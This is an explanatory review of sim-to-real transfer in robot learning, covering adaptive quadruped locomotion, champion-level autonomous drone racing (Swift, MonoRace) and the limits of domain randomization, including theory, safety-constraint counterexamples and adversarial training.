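Explicit estimates can work well when the motion reveals the values. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied restricted joints and added weight on the Unitree Go2. In simulation, policies using either explicit estimates or encodings performed nearly as well as a policy given the true values, and better than a single network that mapped the history directly to actions. The researchers chose explicit estimates for the real robot because a person can inspect them, and ran ten trials per condition.

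| Change to the robot | Success with adaptation | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 80% | 20% |
| One leg limited to 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 70% | 30% |
| 5 kg payload | 50% | 0% |

The policy without adaptation received the description of an unmodified Go2, so it was a weaker baseline than a policy trained to be robust without a description.

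*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a real arm to compare several ways of training the estimator. The arm had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target, with four boxes and three surfaces. The researchers trained three policies per method and ran 60 real attempts per test. In the harder version, the box's centre of mass also varied.

| Training of the estimator | Success, fixed centre of mass | Success, varied centre of mass |
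|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% | 32% |
| Predict the physical values | 71% | 33% |
| Help a second network predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy's own objective | 78% | 31% |

Predicting physical values hardly helped, and in the harder version it earned slightly less reward than using no estimator. Predicting the next state worked best in that version. The last method was unreliable. One of its three policies failed to learn the task even in simulation, while the best reached 63% on the real arm. In a separate simulated pendulum task, predicting physical values was among the better methods, so no approach was best in every task. The policies without an estimator also had no memory, and Iannotta and colleagues leave a comparison with recurrent policies to future work.

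### Teacher and student on ANYmal

A year before RMA, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used privileged information to train a complete new policy. They first trained a teacher in simulation with reinforcement learning. It received the terrain height at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction, and any outside push, $x_t$, along with the robot's own measurements, $o_t$. A student then learned to reproduce both the teacher's action $\bar{a}_t$ and its internal encoding $\bar{l}_t$ from $o_t$ and a two-second history $H$ of body measurements:

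$$\mathcal{L}=\big(\bar{a}_t(o_t,x_t)-a_t(o_t,H)\big)^2+\big(\bar{l}_t(o_t,x_t)-l_t(H)\big)^2$$

As in RMA, the student learned from situations its own actions led to. The main difference is that RMA keeps the base policy and replaces only its encoding, while Lee and colleagues also train the student's actions.

A policy with a 0.4-second history did not learn to balance when trained directly by reinforcement learning, but the same network learned to walk by imitating the teacher. Not every task requires a teacher, since the policies with memory for puck-pushing and OpenAI's robot hand learned without one.

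A longer history helped most on steps. In simulation, the policy with only 20 milliseconds of history failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. A policy with two seconds of history could still use the front legs' collision to set how high the hind legs lifted. The longer history also reduced the robot's drift under a sideways push by 35.5%, but made little difference on smooth slopes.

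On the real ANYmal, the student climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, although training had included no payloads. It also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition, without a failure. The simulator used a learned motor model like the one in the previous section, so memory alone does not explain these results.

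### Longer memory for unfamiliar bodies

Learning to walk with an unfamiliar body may take longer than the half second needed to recognize a slippery floor. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a transformer, a network that can draw directly on earlier observations. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds and is kept after a fall. Training maximizes the total reward over several attempts, so a clumsy first attempt can be worthwhile if it improves later ones.

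The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score, from 0 to 1, measures progress toward a goal.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 |
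| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

The recurrent network's low score indicates that the type of network matters, not just varied training. Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

In tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues locked a quadruped's knee while it was walking. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs, and walked again after two or three seconds. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began swinging its thighs widely enough to move. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked on its third. These filmed demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but without success rates we can't tell how reliable they are. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for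 one robot.

If engineers know the robot's body, they can give the policy a description of it. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) did this with the standard files that list a robot's links and joints, and ran one policy on several real quadrupeds. These files do not record faults that develop during a walk, such as a knee locking.

### Ambiguous histories and falls

A policy that relies on memory can adapt only to conditions that have already affected the robot. For example, walking on dry concrete gives no evidence about the friction of ice a metre ahead. Lee and colleagues note that their robot, which has no camera, will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

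Imitating a teacher is also difficult when the teacher has information the student lacks. Suppose a wall has one opening, equally likely to be on the left or the right. A teacher that knows where the opening is steers toward it. A student without that information, trained to minimize squared error, learns the average of the two actions and walks into the wall. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that this averaging can even make a student act at random.

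The student would do better to feel along the wall, but the teacher has no reason to demonstrate this. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes the problem to this missing exploration. RMA has a similar weakness. Its base policy always receives the correct encoding in training, so it gains nothing from test movements that would reveal the friction, whereas LocoFormer's training can reward such movements.

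One remedy, from *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), penalizes the teacher for actions the student cannot match. The problem remains open. *RAIL* (2026) tests another remedy on simulated tasks where copying an unrestricted teacher is not enough.

A robot can also fall before it has gathered enough evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that if some states are impossible to recover from, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run, however long the policy's memory. A robot that breaks a leg in a fall is in such a state. LocoFormer's two-legged robot could use information from its first fall only because it was still able to try again. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden drops on stairs, or rocks blocking several legs at once, sometimes caused RMA to fail.

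A longer history does not always help. In Iannotta and colleagues' pendulum tests, policies that used 10 past transitions usually did slightly better than those that used 30. The researchers think this is because a policy with the longer window acts on incomplete information for more steps at the start of each run.

### Conditions outside the training family

RMA's training included no mattresses, so no encoding represented one. On a mattress, the module could only produce numbers it had learned to associate with similar motion on rigid ground, and the resulting gait happened to work. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet. They do not prove stability outside that range, where unmodeled dynamics had also caused classical adaptive controllers to fail.

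Randomized training doesn't prepare a robot for every condition. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a quadruped policy trained with randomization failed all five real trials with a 15-kilogram payload and all five on oiled plastic. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's motion, and continued training the policy inside that model. Success rose to 80% with the payload and 100% on the oiled plastic.

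## Racing drones that beat human champions

Swift, an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich, was trained in a simulator corrected with less than a minute of real flight data. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In 2025, MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, beat three former world champions. Its developers had no external cameras to measure its flights, so they instead randomized the simulated drone's physics heavily and designed its position estimates to withstand bad sensor data.

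### Gates, speed and delay

In drone racing, small four-propeller aircraft fly through gates in a fixed order. Human pilots steer by remote control, wearing a headset that shows video from a camera on the drone. The drones can exceed 100 kilometres per hour and turn with several times the acceleration of gravity.

An autonomous drone must work out its position from a camera and an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses acceleration and rotation. Speed makes this harder because images blur and the drone travels farther before it can respond. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, while expert pilots take 220 on average. At Swift's top speed of about 22 metres per second, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. The pilots' camera provided 120 images per second to Swift's 30, but the pilots could not feel the drone's acceleration.

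Progress before Swift was slow. Sadeghi and Levine's drone, trained on randomized images, only had to avoid obstacles. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first autonomous drone race, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second. Later systems approached expert lap times only with motion-capture cameras around the track, which gave them almost perfect knowledge of their position.

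### How Swift flew

Swift's track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and a race lasted three laps. The drone estimated its position in three steps:

1. A stereo camera with a built-in motion sensor followed visual features from frame to frame and estimated position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second. Small errors in this estimate add up, so it drifts.
2. A neural network found the corners of the gates in the image. A map gave the position of every gate, so the corners showed where the drone was on the track.
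3. A Kalman filter compared the two estimates, worked out how far the first had drifted, and subtracted the drift.

The policy was a small network with two layers of 128 units. It received 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its own previous action. It set the total thrust and three rotation rates, the same quantities a human pilot controls. A standard flight controller converted these into motor commands.

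At each step, the main reward was proportional to how much closer the drone had come to the next gate. Another term rewarded pointing the camera at that gate, because seeing it improved the position estimate. A collision subtracted 5 points and ended the episode. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

Kaufmann and colleagues fitted their simulator's drag model to real flights on the race track and included the drop in battery voltage under load. The simulator also copied the flight controller closely enough to predict motor commands with less than 1% error.

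### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Even this simulator predicted the drone's motion imperfectly, and it did not reproduce the drift in the position estimate. The researchers flew the simulation-trained policy on the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total, with motion-capture cameras supplying the drone's position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates, and fitted a residual model to each kind of error. This is a form of system identification, like ANYmal's motor network, but it models errors in perception as well as in motion.

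The errors in motion were much the same each time the drone flew the same manoeuvre, so an average was enough to correct them. For a drone in state $s$ with commanded thrust $c$, the corrected acceleration is

$$a(s,c) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\in N_5(s,c)} r_j$$

where $N_5(s,c)$ contains the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and $r_j$ is the simulator's error at moment $j$. The recording supplied only 800 to 1,000 such moments.

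The errors in the position estimate varied from run to run, so the researchers modeled them with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves. For each simulated run, they drew new error curves for position, velocity and orientation. For example, the estimated position might drift left through one turn and gradually return.

The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, without randomizing the drone's physics. It then flew using only onboard sensors. A second round of recording and training changed the lap time in simulation by only about 0.02 seconds.

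In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a conventional trajectory planner and with policies trained with and without domain randomization. Swift finished in every condition, but none of the other methods completed a lap once the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same model of perception errors, those methods got further round the track, but none finished reliably. This test still favoured Swift, because the simulated perception errors came from the model it had trained on.

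### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich. Each pilot had a week to practise on the track, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and motors.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
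| Marvin Schaepper | three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner on average and flew tighter turns. The 60% win rate is weaker evidence of superiority than the times are, since a racer facing an equally good opponent would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two occurred because the human was faster. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew just as hard when it was far ahead, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

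Swift needed a map of the track, motion-capture cameras during preparation, and a room that looked the same as it had in training. The human pilots adapted better. According to NEDO, a Japanese research agency, Swift could not handle conditions such as overly bright lighting. The pilots could also hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked, which Swift had not been trained to do. In a commentary summarized in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon of Delft listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones among the problems still to solve.

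### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

De Croon's own group took on some of these problems with MonoRace. In April 2025, the group entered a competition run by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League. The organizers built the drones, chose the hall and the track, and banned external tracking at every stage, including preparation. The track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and each race was two laps. *Science Robotics* published the team's account in October 2026.

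MonoRace used one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to gates. It was trained on seven synthetic images for every real one. The synthetic images showed gates pasted onto photographs of places like warehouses and empty halls, with random colours, brightness and blur. Like Swift, MonoRace calculated the drone's position from the corners of the gates and a map of the track.

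The two systems differ most in how they control the motors and handle the simulator's errors.

| | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's output | thrust and rotation rates | four motor commands |
| Errors in simulated physics | residual model | randomization |
| Errors in the position estimate | residual model, used in training | checks and corrections during flight |
| Motion capture | in preparation | none |
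| Top speed | about 22 m/s | 28 m/s |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because MonoRace's track was longer.

Before randomizing the drone's parameters, the Delft team estimated those of a simple flight model from recordings of fast flights. They also threw a drone without propellers into the air to measure how its mass distribution affected its spin. During training, they varied nearly every parameter around its estimate, by 15% to 55% depending on the parameter and the policy.

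### Randomization and motor limits

Racing requires almost full power, so the simulator must accurately model what happens when the motors reach their limit. When motors reached their limit in Swift, the flight controller scaled down all four motor signals to preserve the drone's rotation, and the simulator reproduced that behaviour. Bahnam and colleagues removed the flight controller's usual control loops. Their network, with three layers of 64 units, set the power of each motor 500 times a second and could go from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

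The randomized parameters included maximum motor speed, which varied by 15% in training the fastest policy, M16, and by 40% in training the slowest, M23. Thrust grows with the square of motor speed, so a motor that is 15% slower loses 28% of its maximum thrust, and one that is 40% slower loses 64%. A policy trained for the weaker motor has to keep more power in reserve when it turns.

One early policy switched the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum, which overheated them. Xu and Tran's pendulum policy had broken its cart's wheel in a similar way. The Delft researchers added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands $u_i$, which range from 0 to 1:

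$$p_k = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max\big(|u_i[k]-u_i[k-1]|-\Delta,\;0\big)$$

For M16, $\lambda$ was 0.1 and $\Delta$ was 0.5, so changes of up to half power carried no penalty. Switching all four motors between zero and full power at every simulated step (0.01 seconds) would lose 20 points per second, twice the penalty for a crash.

Each policy is named for its approximate two-lap time in seconds. M23 succeeded in 88% of its 43 real flights. M17, which won the competition's time trial, succeeded in five of seven. The team gave the policies different rewards as well as different randomization, so the trade-off between speed and reliability did not come from randomization alone.

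The simulator predicted completion times well but not crashes. It left out errors in the camera-based position estimate, which caused some of the real crashes. During M16's fastest flight, the measured forces sometimes differed from the flight model by more than 30%, and the drone still finished. Bahnam and colleagues credit heavy randomization for this, but all six competition policies used it, so the flights include no comparison with a policy trained without it.

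### Sensor failures that the simulator left out

M17 crashed in two of four flights. Both crashes began when hard turns and vibration together pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, which made its readings wildly wrong. The researchers programmed the drone to compare each reading with the acceleration that the flight model predicted, and to use the prediction when the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared. After this change, M17 completed all three of its flights.

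A different failure came from the camera cable, which bent during hard acceleration, touched other electronics and picked up interference. This corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone crashed in two of these flights. It completed another flight with half its images corrupted, because its software rejected gate corners that did not fit the expected position.

Impacts and repairs also shifted the camera's angle. When this happened, the team flew a lap with one of the safer policies and used the position estimates to calculate where the gates should have appeared in each image. A search program adjusted the assumed camera angles until the calculated gates overlapped the observed ones as closely as possible. In simulated tests, this recovered the angles to within a degree on average. The method used only recordings from the drone, whereas Swift's developers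 had used motion capture to measure its perception errors.

These repairs help explain how MonoRace won with randomization when Kaufmann and colleagues' randomized policy could not finish a lap. MonoRace's developers randomized around parameters measured in fast flight and fixed many perception errors directly instead of training the policy to tolerate them. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same drone and track.

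### The knockout races

MonoRace beat three human pilots in succession, all of whom crashed or dropped out. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59. It also won the final, although neither drone recorded a finishing time. Its two recorded times were well below those of the two humans who raced for third place, who took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls MonoRace's win the first victory by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. MonoRace did less well in a race among four autonomous drones, finishing third. It was far faster than some of the others but had no means of detecting them, and it flew into one it was about to lap.

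At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The deciding race ended when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to the news agency Bernama.

### Racing against several drones

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained policies to race in a group. The simulator included the air pushed down by other drones' propellers. Each policy raced against earlier versions of itself and policies trained by other methods, so the opponents varied much as friction or mass varies in domain randomization.

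Without further training, the policies then flew on a track with Swift's layout. Their opponent was again Marvin Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion.

| Race | Pilot | Average share of race completed | Best first lap | Best race time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | policy | 100% | 5.54 s | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 100% | 6.63 s | 17.11 s |
| One against one | policy | 100% | 5.76 s | 16.28 s |
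| One against one | Schaepper | 53% | 6.06 s | 17.09 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | policies | 92% | 6.00 s | 16.64 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 58% | 6.55 s | 25.78 s |

Schaepper flew only nine races against the policies, usually from behind, and often crashed while trying to catch up. Motion-capture cameras also gave the policies their own position and the position and speed of every competitor, while Schaepper had only the video from his drone. Kaufmann and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had called such comparisons unfair to human pilots. The results are therefore better evidence about control and tactics than about complete autonomous racing.

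The effect of varied opponents is clearer in simulation. When four policies trained to fly alone raced each other, there was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate because they all chose the same line. Four policies that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the race on average because they had adapted to their particular training partners. Policies trained against varied opponents completed about 90% in races of four, and their average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than the solo policies'. They completed 56% in races of eight, which had more drones than they had met in training.

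### SkyDreamer: from gate images to motor commands

Swift and MonoRace both calculate a position and pass it to the policy. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single system to go from images to motor commands. A separate network first reduces each camera image to a black-and-white mask of the gates, which removes most differences in colour and lighting. SkyDreamer receives this mask rather than the raw image, along with the drone's rotation rates and propeller speeds.

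Its main component is a world model, a network that learns from simulated flights to predict what will happen next. The policy trains on these predictions, which avoids rendering an image for every step. During training, the world model also learns to reconstruct privileged information, including the drone's position, camera angle and physical parameters. In flight, it therefore estimates these values continuously from recent sensor readings. This is explicit online adaptation, like that of the quadrupeds in the previous section.

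The estimates remove the need to recalibrate the camera's angle after a crash. They also let SkyDreamer detect when a draining battery kept the propellers from reaching their usual maximum speed, and it changed its flight path to suit. On real tracks, it reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g, with all computation on board. Of four earlier image-based systems that Verraest and colleagues list, only one flew with real camera images, and it reached 2 g. They describe SkyDreamer's performance as "likely" champion-level because it has not raced against champions.

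### Why racing suits simulation

Free flight avoids contact, the hardest part of simulating robots. A robot hand makes and breaks contact many times in one task. MonoRace's simulator, by contrast, treated the drone as a single point and ended the episode if it hit a gate, so it needed no model of what happens after an impact. Air flow around a fast drone is complicated, but its effects on the drone's motion are smooth enough to fit with short formulas or a few hundred measurements.

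The objective is also easy to express as a reward, because the drone's progress toward the next gate can be measured at every step. Teams can also tolerate crashes. The Delft team crashed, repaired and recalibrated its drones during the competition.

Racing also allows training for one known course. Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates as part of MonoRace, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it flew without a preloaded map. The hall and the drones were new to the team, so the victory shows transfer to unfamiliar equipment and surroundings, but it does not show that the drone could fly through a building it had no map of. SkyDreamer also needs a map of its track. MonoRace's vision software works only with rectangular gates, whereas human pilots can adapt to a new gate shape without training.

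Some of these limits are easing. *On Your Own* (2025) reports professional-level racing in halls without motion capture, under several kinds of lighting, and with no residual model fitted to external measurements. In Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech team at an autonomous race in America describes software that maps the drone's surroundings during flight. Wind is still largely untested, because all the races against champions described here took place indoors.

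## Failures that randomization does not prevent

The Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a bicycle robot from the Robotics and AI Institute, rides mountain-bike trails over gravel, roots and rock. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained it in simulation on 46 kilometres of synthetic trail. Removing the randomization barely changed the simulated results, but the real robot then fell immediately. With randomization it could ride outdoors, but 77 of its 79 runs still ended in a fall.

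### The bicycle robot

Fifty times a second, the policy sets the speed of the rear wheel, the steering angle and the positions of two upper-body joints. A camera and laser scanners supply a map of the ground ahead, which the policy reads at 256 points spaced 20 centimetres apart. For each point, the map gives the height and whether it belongs to the trail.

During training, the researchers varied friction between 0.5 and 1.2, mass by 10% and the centre of mass by 3 centimetres in each direction. They also pushed the robot and added sensor noise. For comparison, they trained a second policy without any of this. They tested both policies on 4,000 simulated robots at each of five levels of difficulty.

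| Difficulty | Survival, randomized | Survival, not randomized | Speed, randomized | Speed, not randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% | 2.74 m/s | 2.41 m/s |
| 1 | 93% | 97% | 2.70 m/s | 2.58 m/s |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 2.72 m/s | 2.65 m/s |
| 3 | 86% | 94% | 2.71 m/s | 2.70 m/s |
| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% | 2.67 m/s | 2.68 m/s |

In simulation, the policy trained without randomization was slightly slower on most levels but survived more often, so an engineer comparing survival rates would have chosen it. On the real robot, such policies made the robot vibrate strongly and fall instantly. The researchers removed sensor noise and physics randomization at the same time, so the comparison does not show which of the two was needed for transfer.

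Indoors, the final randomized policy worked well. It completed 130 laps in a row on a flat, clearly marked track, averaging 6.85 seconds per lap compared with 6.1 in simulation. Outdoors, the team tested it over four days on a trail in Zurich about a kilometre long and measured how far the robot rode before falling. They summarized the runs with Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of runs still upright after distance $d$:

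$$\hat{S}(d)=\prod_{d_i\le d}\Big(1-\frac{f_i}{n_i}\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of falls at distance $d_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of runs that reached that distance. If 20 runs reach 50 metres and one robot falls there, the curve drops by a twentieth of its current height. The two runs that ended in a controlled stop count as upright until the stop.

On April 8, the curves reached one half at 25 metres on the upper part of the trail, which has built obstacles, and at 77 metres on the lower part. On April 24, the distances were 6 and 25 metres, and the team stopped after ten runs. On May 8, they were 90 and 74 metres. Only April 24 differed significantly from the other days, so the apparent improvement on the upper part between April 8 and May 8 could be due to chance.

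The trees came into leaf between the two April tests, and the share of the ridden path that the vision system marked as off the trail rose from 3% to 12%. The researchers then retrained the vision system on new recordings, changed how the map filled in missing areas, and later widened the randomization ranges slightly. The curves therefore come from different versions of the robot as well as different days.

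Leaving out April 24 and the two controlled stops, Jenelten and colleagues sorted 67 runs by what went wrong:

- In 23 runs, the robot left the trail, either because a disturbance threw it off course or because the vision system had marked the wrong ground as trail.
- In 20, a wheel slipped on dry gravel and the robot could not recover.
- In 14, it hit something narrow, such as a root or a thin trunk.
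- In 10, the map of the ground was wrong, often because tall grass or branches appeared as solid walls.

Slipping remained common even though the researchers had randomized friction and chosen cautious values for it. A single friction coefficient is probably a poor description of loose stones that roll under a tyre. Many of the narrow obstacles are too small to appear in the height measurements, and randomizing physical parameters over wider ranges will not help a policy steer around a root that is missing from its observations.

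### When randomization provably works

Chen and colleagues prove when a policy trained with domain randomization will do well on the real system. They define its loss as how much less reward it collects there than the best possible policy for that system.

Suppose there are $M$ equally likely training simulators, one of which matches reality, and define a policy's loss in a simulator as how far it scores below the best policy for that simulator. If some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, then the policy with the best average score, which randomized training selects, has an average loss of at most $C$. Its losses across all $M$ simulators therefore add up to at most $MC$. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the simulator that matches reality is also at most $MC$.

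The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is small, which usually requires memory. For example, suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each step, but only one button works, and which one works differs between the two simulators. Without memory, a policy can do no better than press each button half the time, so it loses about $H/2$ of its $H$ steps. A policy with memory can try one button and switch if it fails, losing at most one step.

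Real simulators can be too similar to tell apart with certainty. For that case, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. Since the total grows roughly with the square root of $H$, the loss per step shrinks on longer runs. They also construct families of simulators in which every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ in one member, so no training method could remove the square root in general.

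Engineers normally draw friction or mass from a continuous range, which contains infinitely many simulators and gives the exact real one a probability of zero. The proof then needs a form of smoothness. Near reality, a small change in the simulator must cause only a small change in the policy's score, at most $L$ times the size of the change. If $p_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\epsilon$ of reality, the loss is at most

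$$\frac{C}{p_\epsilon} + L\epsilon$$

This expression shows one drawback of wide ranges. If there are five parameters and only a tenth of each range resembles the real robot, then $p_\epsilon$ is one in 100,000 and the first term is 100,000 times $C$. This is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be far smaller, but a limit that large is useless as a guarantee. If no training simulator is close to reality, $p_\epsilon$ is zero and the theorem gives no limit.

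The bicycle robot violates the theory's assumptions in at least two ways. It cannot get up after a fall, so it cannot reach every state from every other state. Its simulator also contained no tall grass that looks solid but gives way. The theory further assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole family, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

### A safety limit broken by a small error

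A policy trained in a nearly exact simulator can still break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves this with a small counterexample. Each step has a reward and a separate cost, which might count collisions or excessive joint speeds. The policy must collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total expected cost below a fixed limit.

The example has a starting state and two states that the system never leaves once it enters them. One gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives zero reward and zero cost. The policy chooses only once, between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the table, the simulation error is one percentage point and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, so the total expected cost is 9 times the probability of entering the costly state.

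| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance, real | Total cost, simulated | Total cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 51% | 52% | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| $a_2$ | 50% | 51% | 4.50 | 4.59 |

If the limit is 4.59, training selects $a_1$, because it yields more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. In reality $a_1$ exceeds the limit, and only $a_2$ would have been safe. Even a tiny simulation error can cause this failure, because the limit can be set to the exact value that $a_1$ reaches in simulation.

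The violation here is only 2%, and it shrinks along with the error. It occurs because reward and cost rise together, so training pushes the cost to its limit and leaves no margin. The training simulators in the example are all identical, so it shows what happens when every simulator shares an error and randomizing over them cannot help.

Using ordinary domain randomization, As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The policies respected their limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines.

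### Ranges that are too wide or in the wrong place

A range can also be narrow, plausible and wrong. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, describe how a quadruped fails when its range lies entirely to one side of the true value:

- If the simulated robots are all too heavy, the policy learns to lift the body too high, and the real robot tips over.
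- If they are all too light, it crouches. The feet then collide with things more often, the joints carry more torque, and parts wear out sooner.
- If the simulated floors all have too much grip, the policy relies on friction that isn't there, and the robot slips and falls.

The researchers show these failures in pictures but do not report how often they occurred. In each case, the policy walks normally in simulation, so the failure does not show up in its score there. A randomization range that was once suitable can also become unsuitable, as when OpenAI's block-turning policy lost most of its performance after changes to the robot hand.

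Widening the randomization range enough to be sure it includes the real robot can make the policy too cautious, and in the pendulum study the widest randomization lowered the return. Drawing parameters independently can also produce physically impossible robots, which Lee warns against. For example, a simulated arm may become much heavier while its resistance to rotation stays the same. A policy trained to handle such arms performs worse on real ones for no benefit.

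Randomizing a simulator's parameters does not cover factors that the simulator omits. Lee describes a common omission, the time the policy takes to compute its next action. Many simulators pause during this computation, so the action applies to the exact state the policy observed, whereas a real robot keeps moving. Unless engineers add this delay to the simulator, training covers only a delay of zero. The earlier one-variable example showed that omitting a delay can make a controller unstable for every value in its range. Filters that smooth sensor noise add more delay, so Lee advises copying them into the simulator too.

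### Random forces as a substitute

If engineers can't list every error, they can disturb the simulated robot without modeling any particular cause. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared methods of zero-shot transfer on real robot tasks and found that simply applying random forces in the simulator worked as well as randomizing its physical parameters or using a recurrent network that adapts online.

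A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a robot pushes an object with force $F$, and the object has mass $m$ in the simulator but $m(1+\delta)$ in reality. An additional force $f$ gives the simulated object the correct acceleration if

$$\frac{F+f}{m}=\frac{F}{m(1+\delta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f=-\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\,F$$

If the real object is 20% heavier than the simulated one, an added force opposing the push with 17% of the push's strength makes the simulated object move like the real one. Other forces can reproduce the effects of extra friction, slack in a joint or a weak motor. Random forces sometimes approximate each of these, so a policy that tolerates them has trained on many modelling errors at once, and the engineer needs to adjust only the forces' strength.

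Applying random forces during training only partly substitutes for randomizing physical parameters such as mass. An object heavier than the simulated one resists every push, whereas random forces change direction and partly cancel out. Training with a fixed mass also doesn't reward a policy with memory for learning to estimate it. Forces on the robot also can't reproduce sensor delays or perception errors, such as mistaking a patch of grass for a wall.

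The result is therefore a useful check on more elaborate methods. A team that credits its success to 50 randomized parameters should test whether random pushes alone would have worked as well. On other tasks the extra detail clearly mattered. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, needed models of delay and slack even though its training already included small random forces.

### Adversarial training and attacks

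Random disturbances rarely occur in the worst possible order. Suppose a swaying robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from the worse of two directions. If the directions are random, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. If each training run contains ten pushes and a fall scores zero, the weakness lowers the average score by only about 0.1%, so training may do little to correct it.

An adversary can produce the harmful sequence every time. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy, $\nu$, to apply forces that reduce the robot's reward. The two policies play against each other:

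$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

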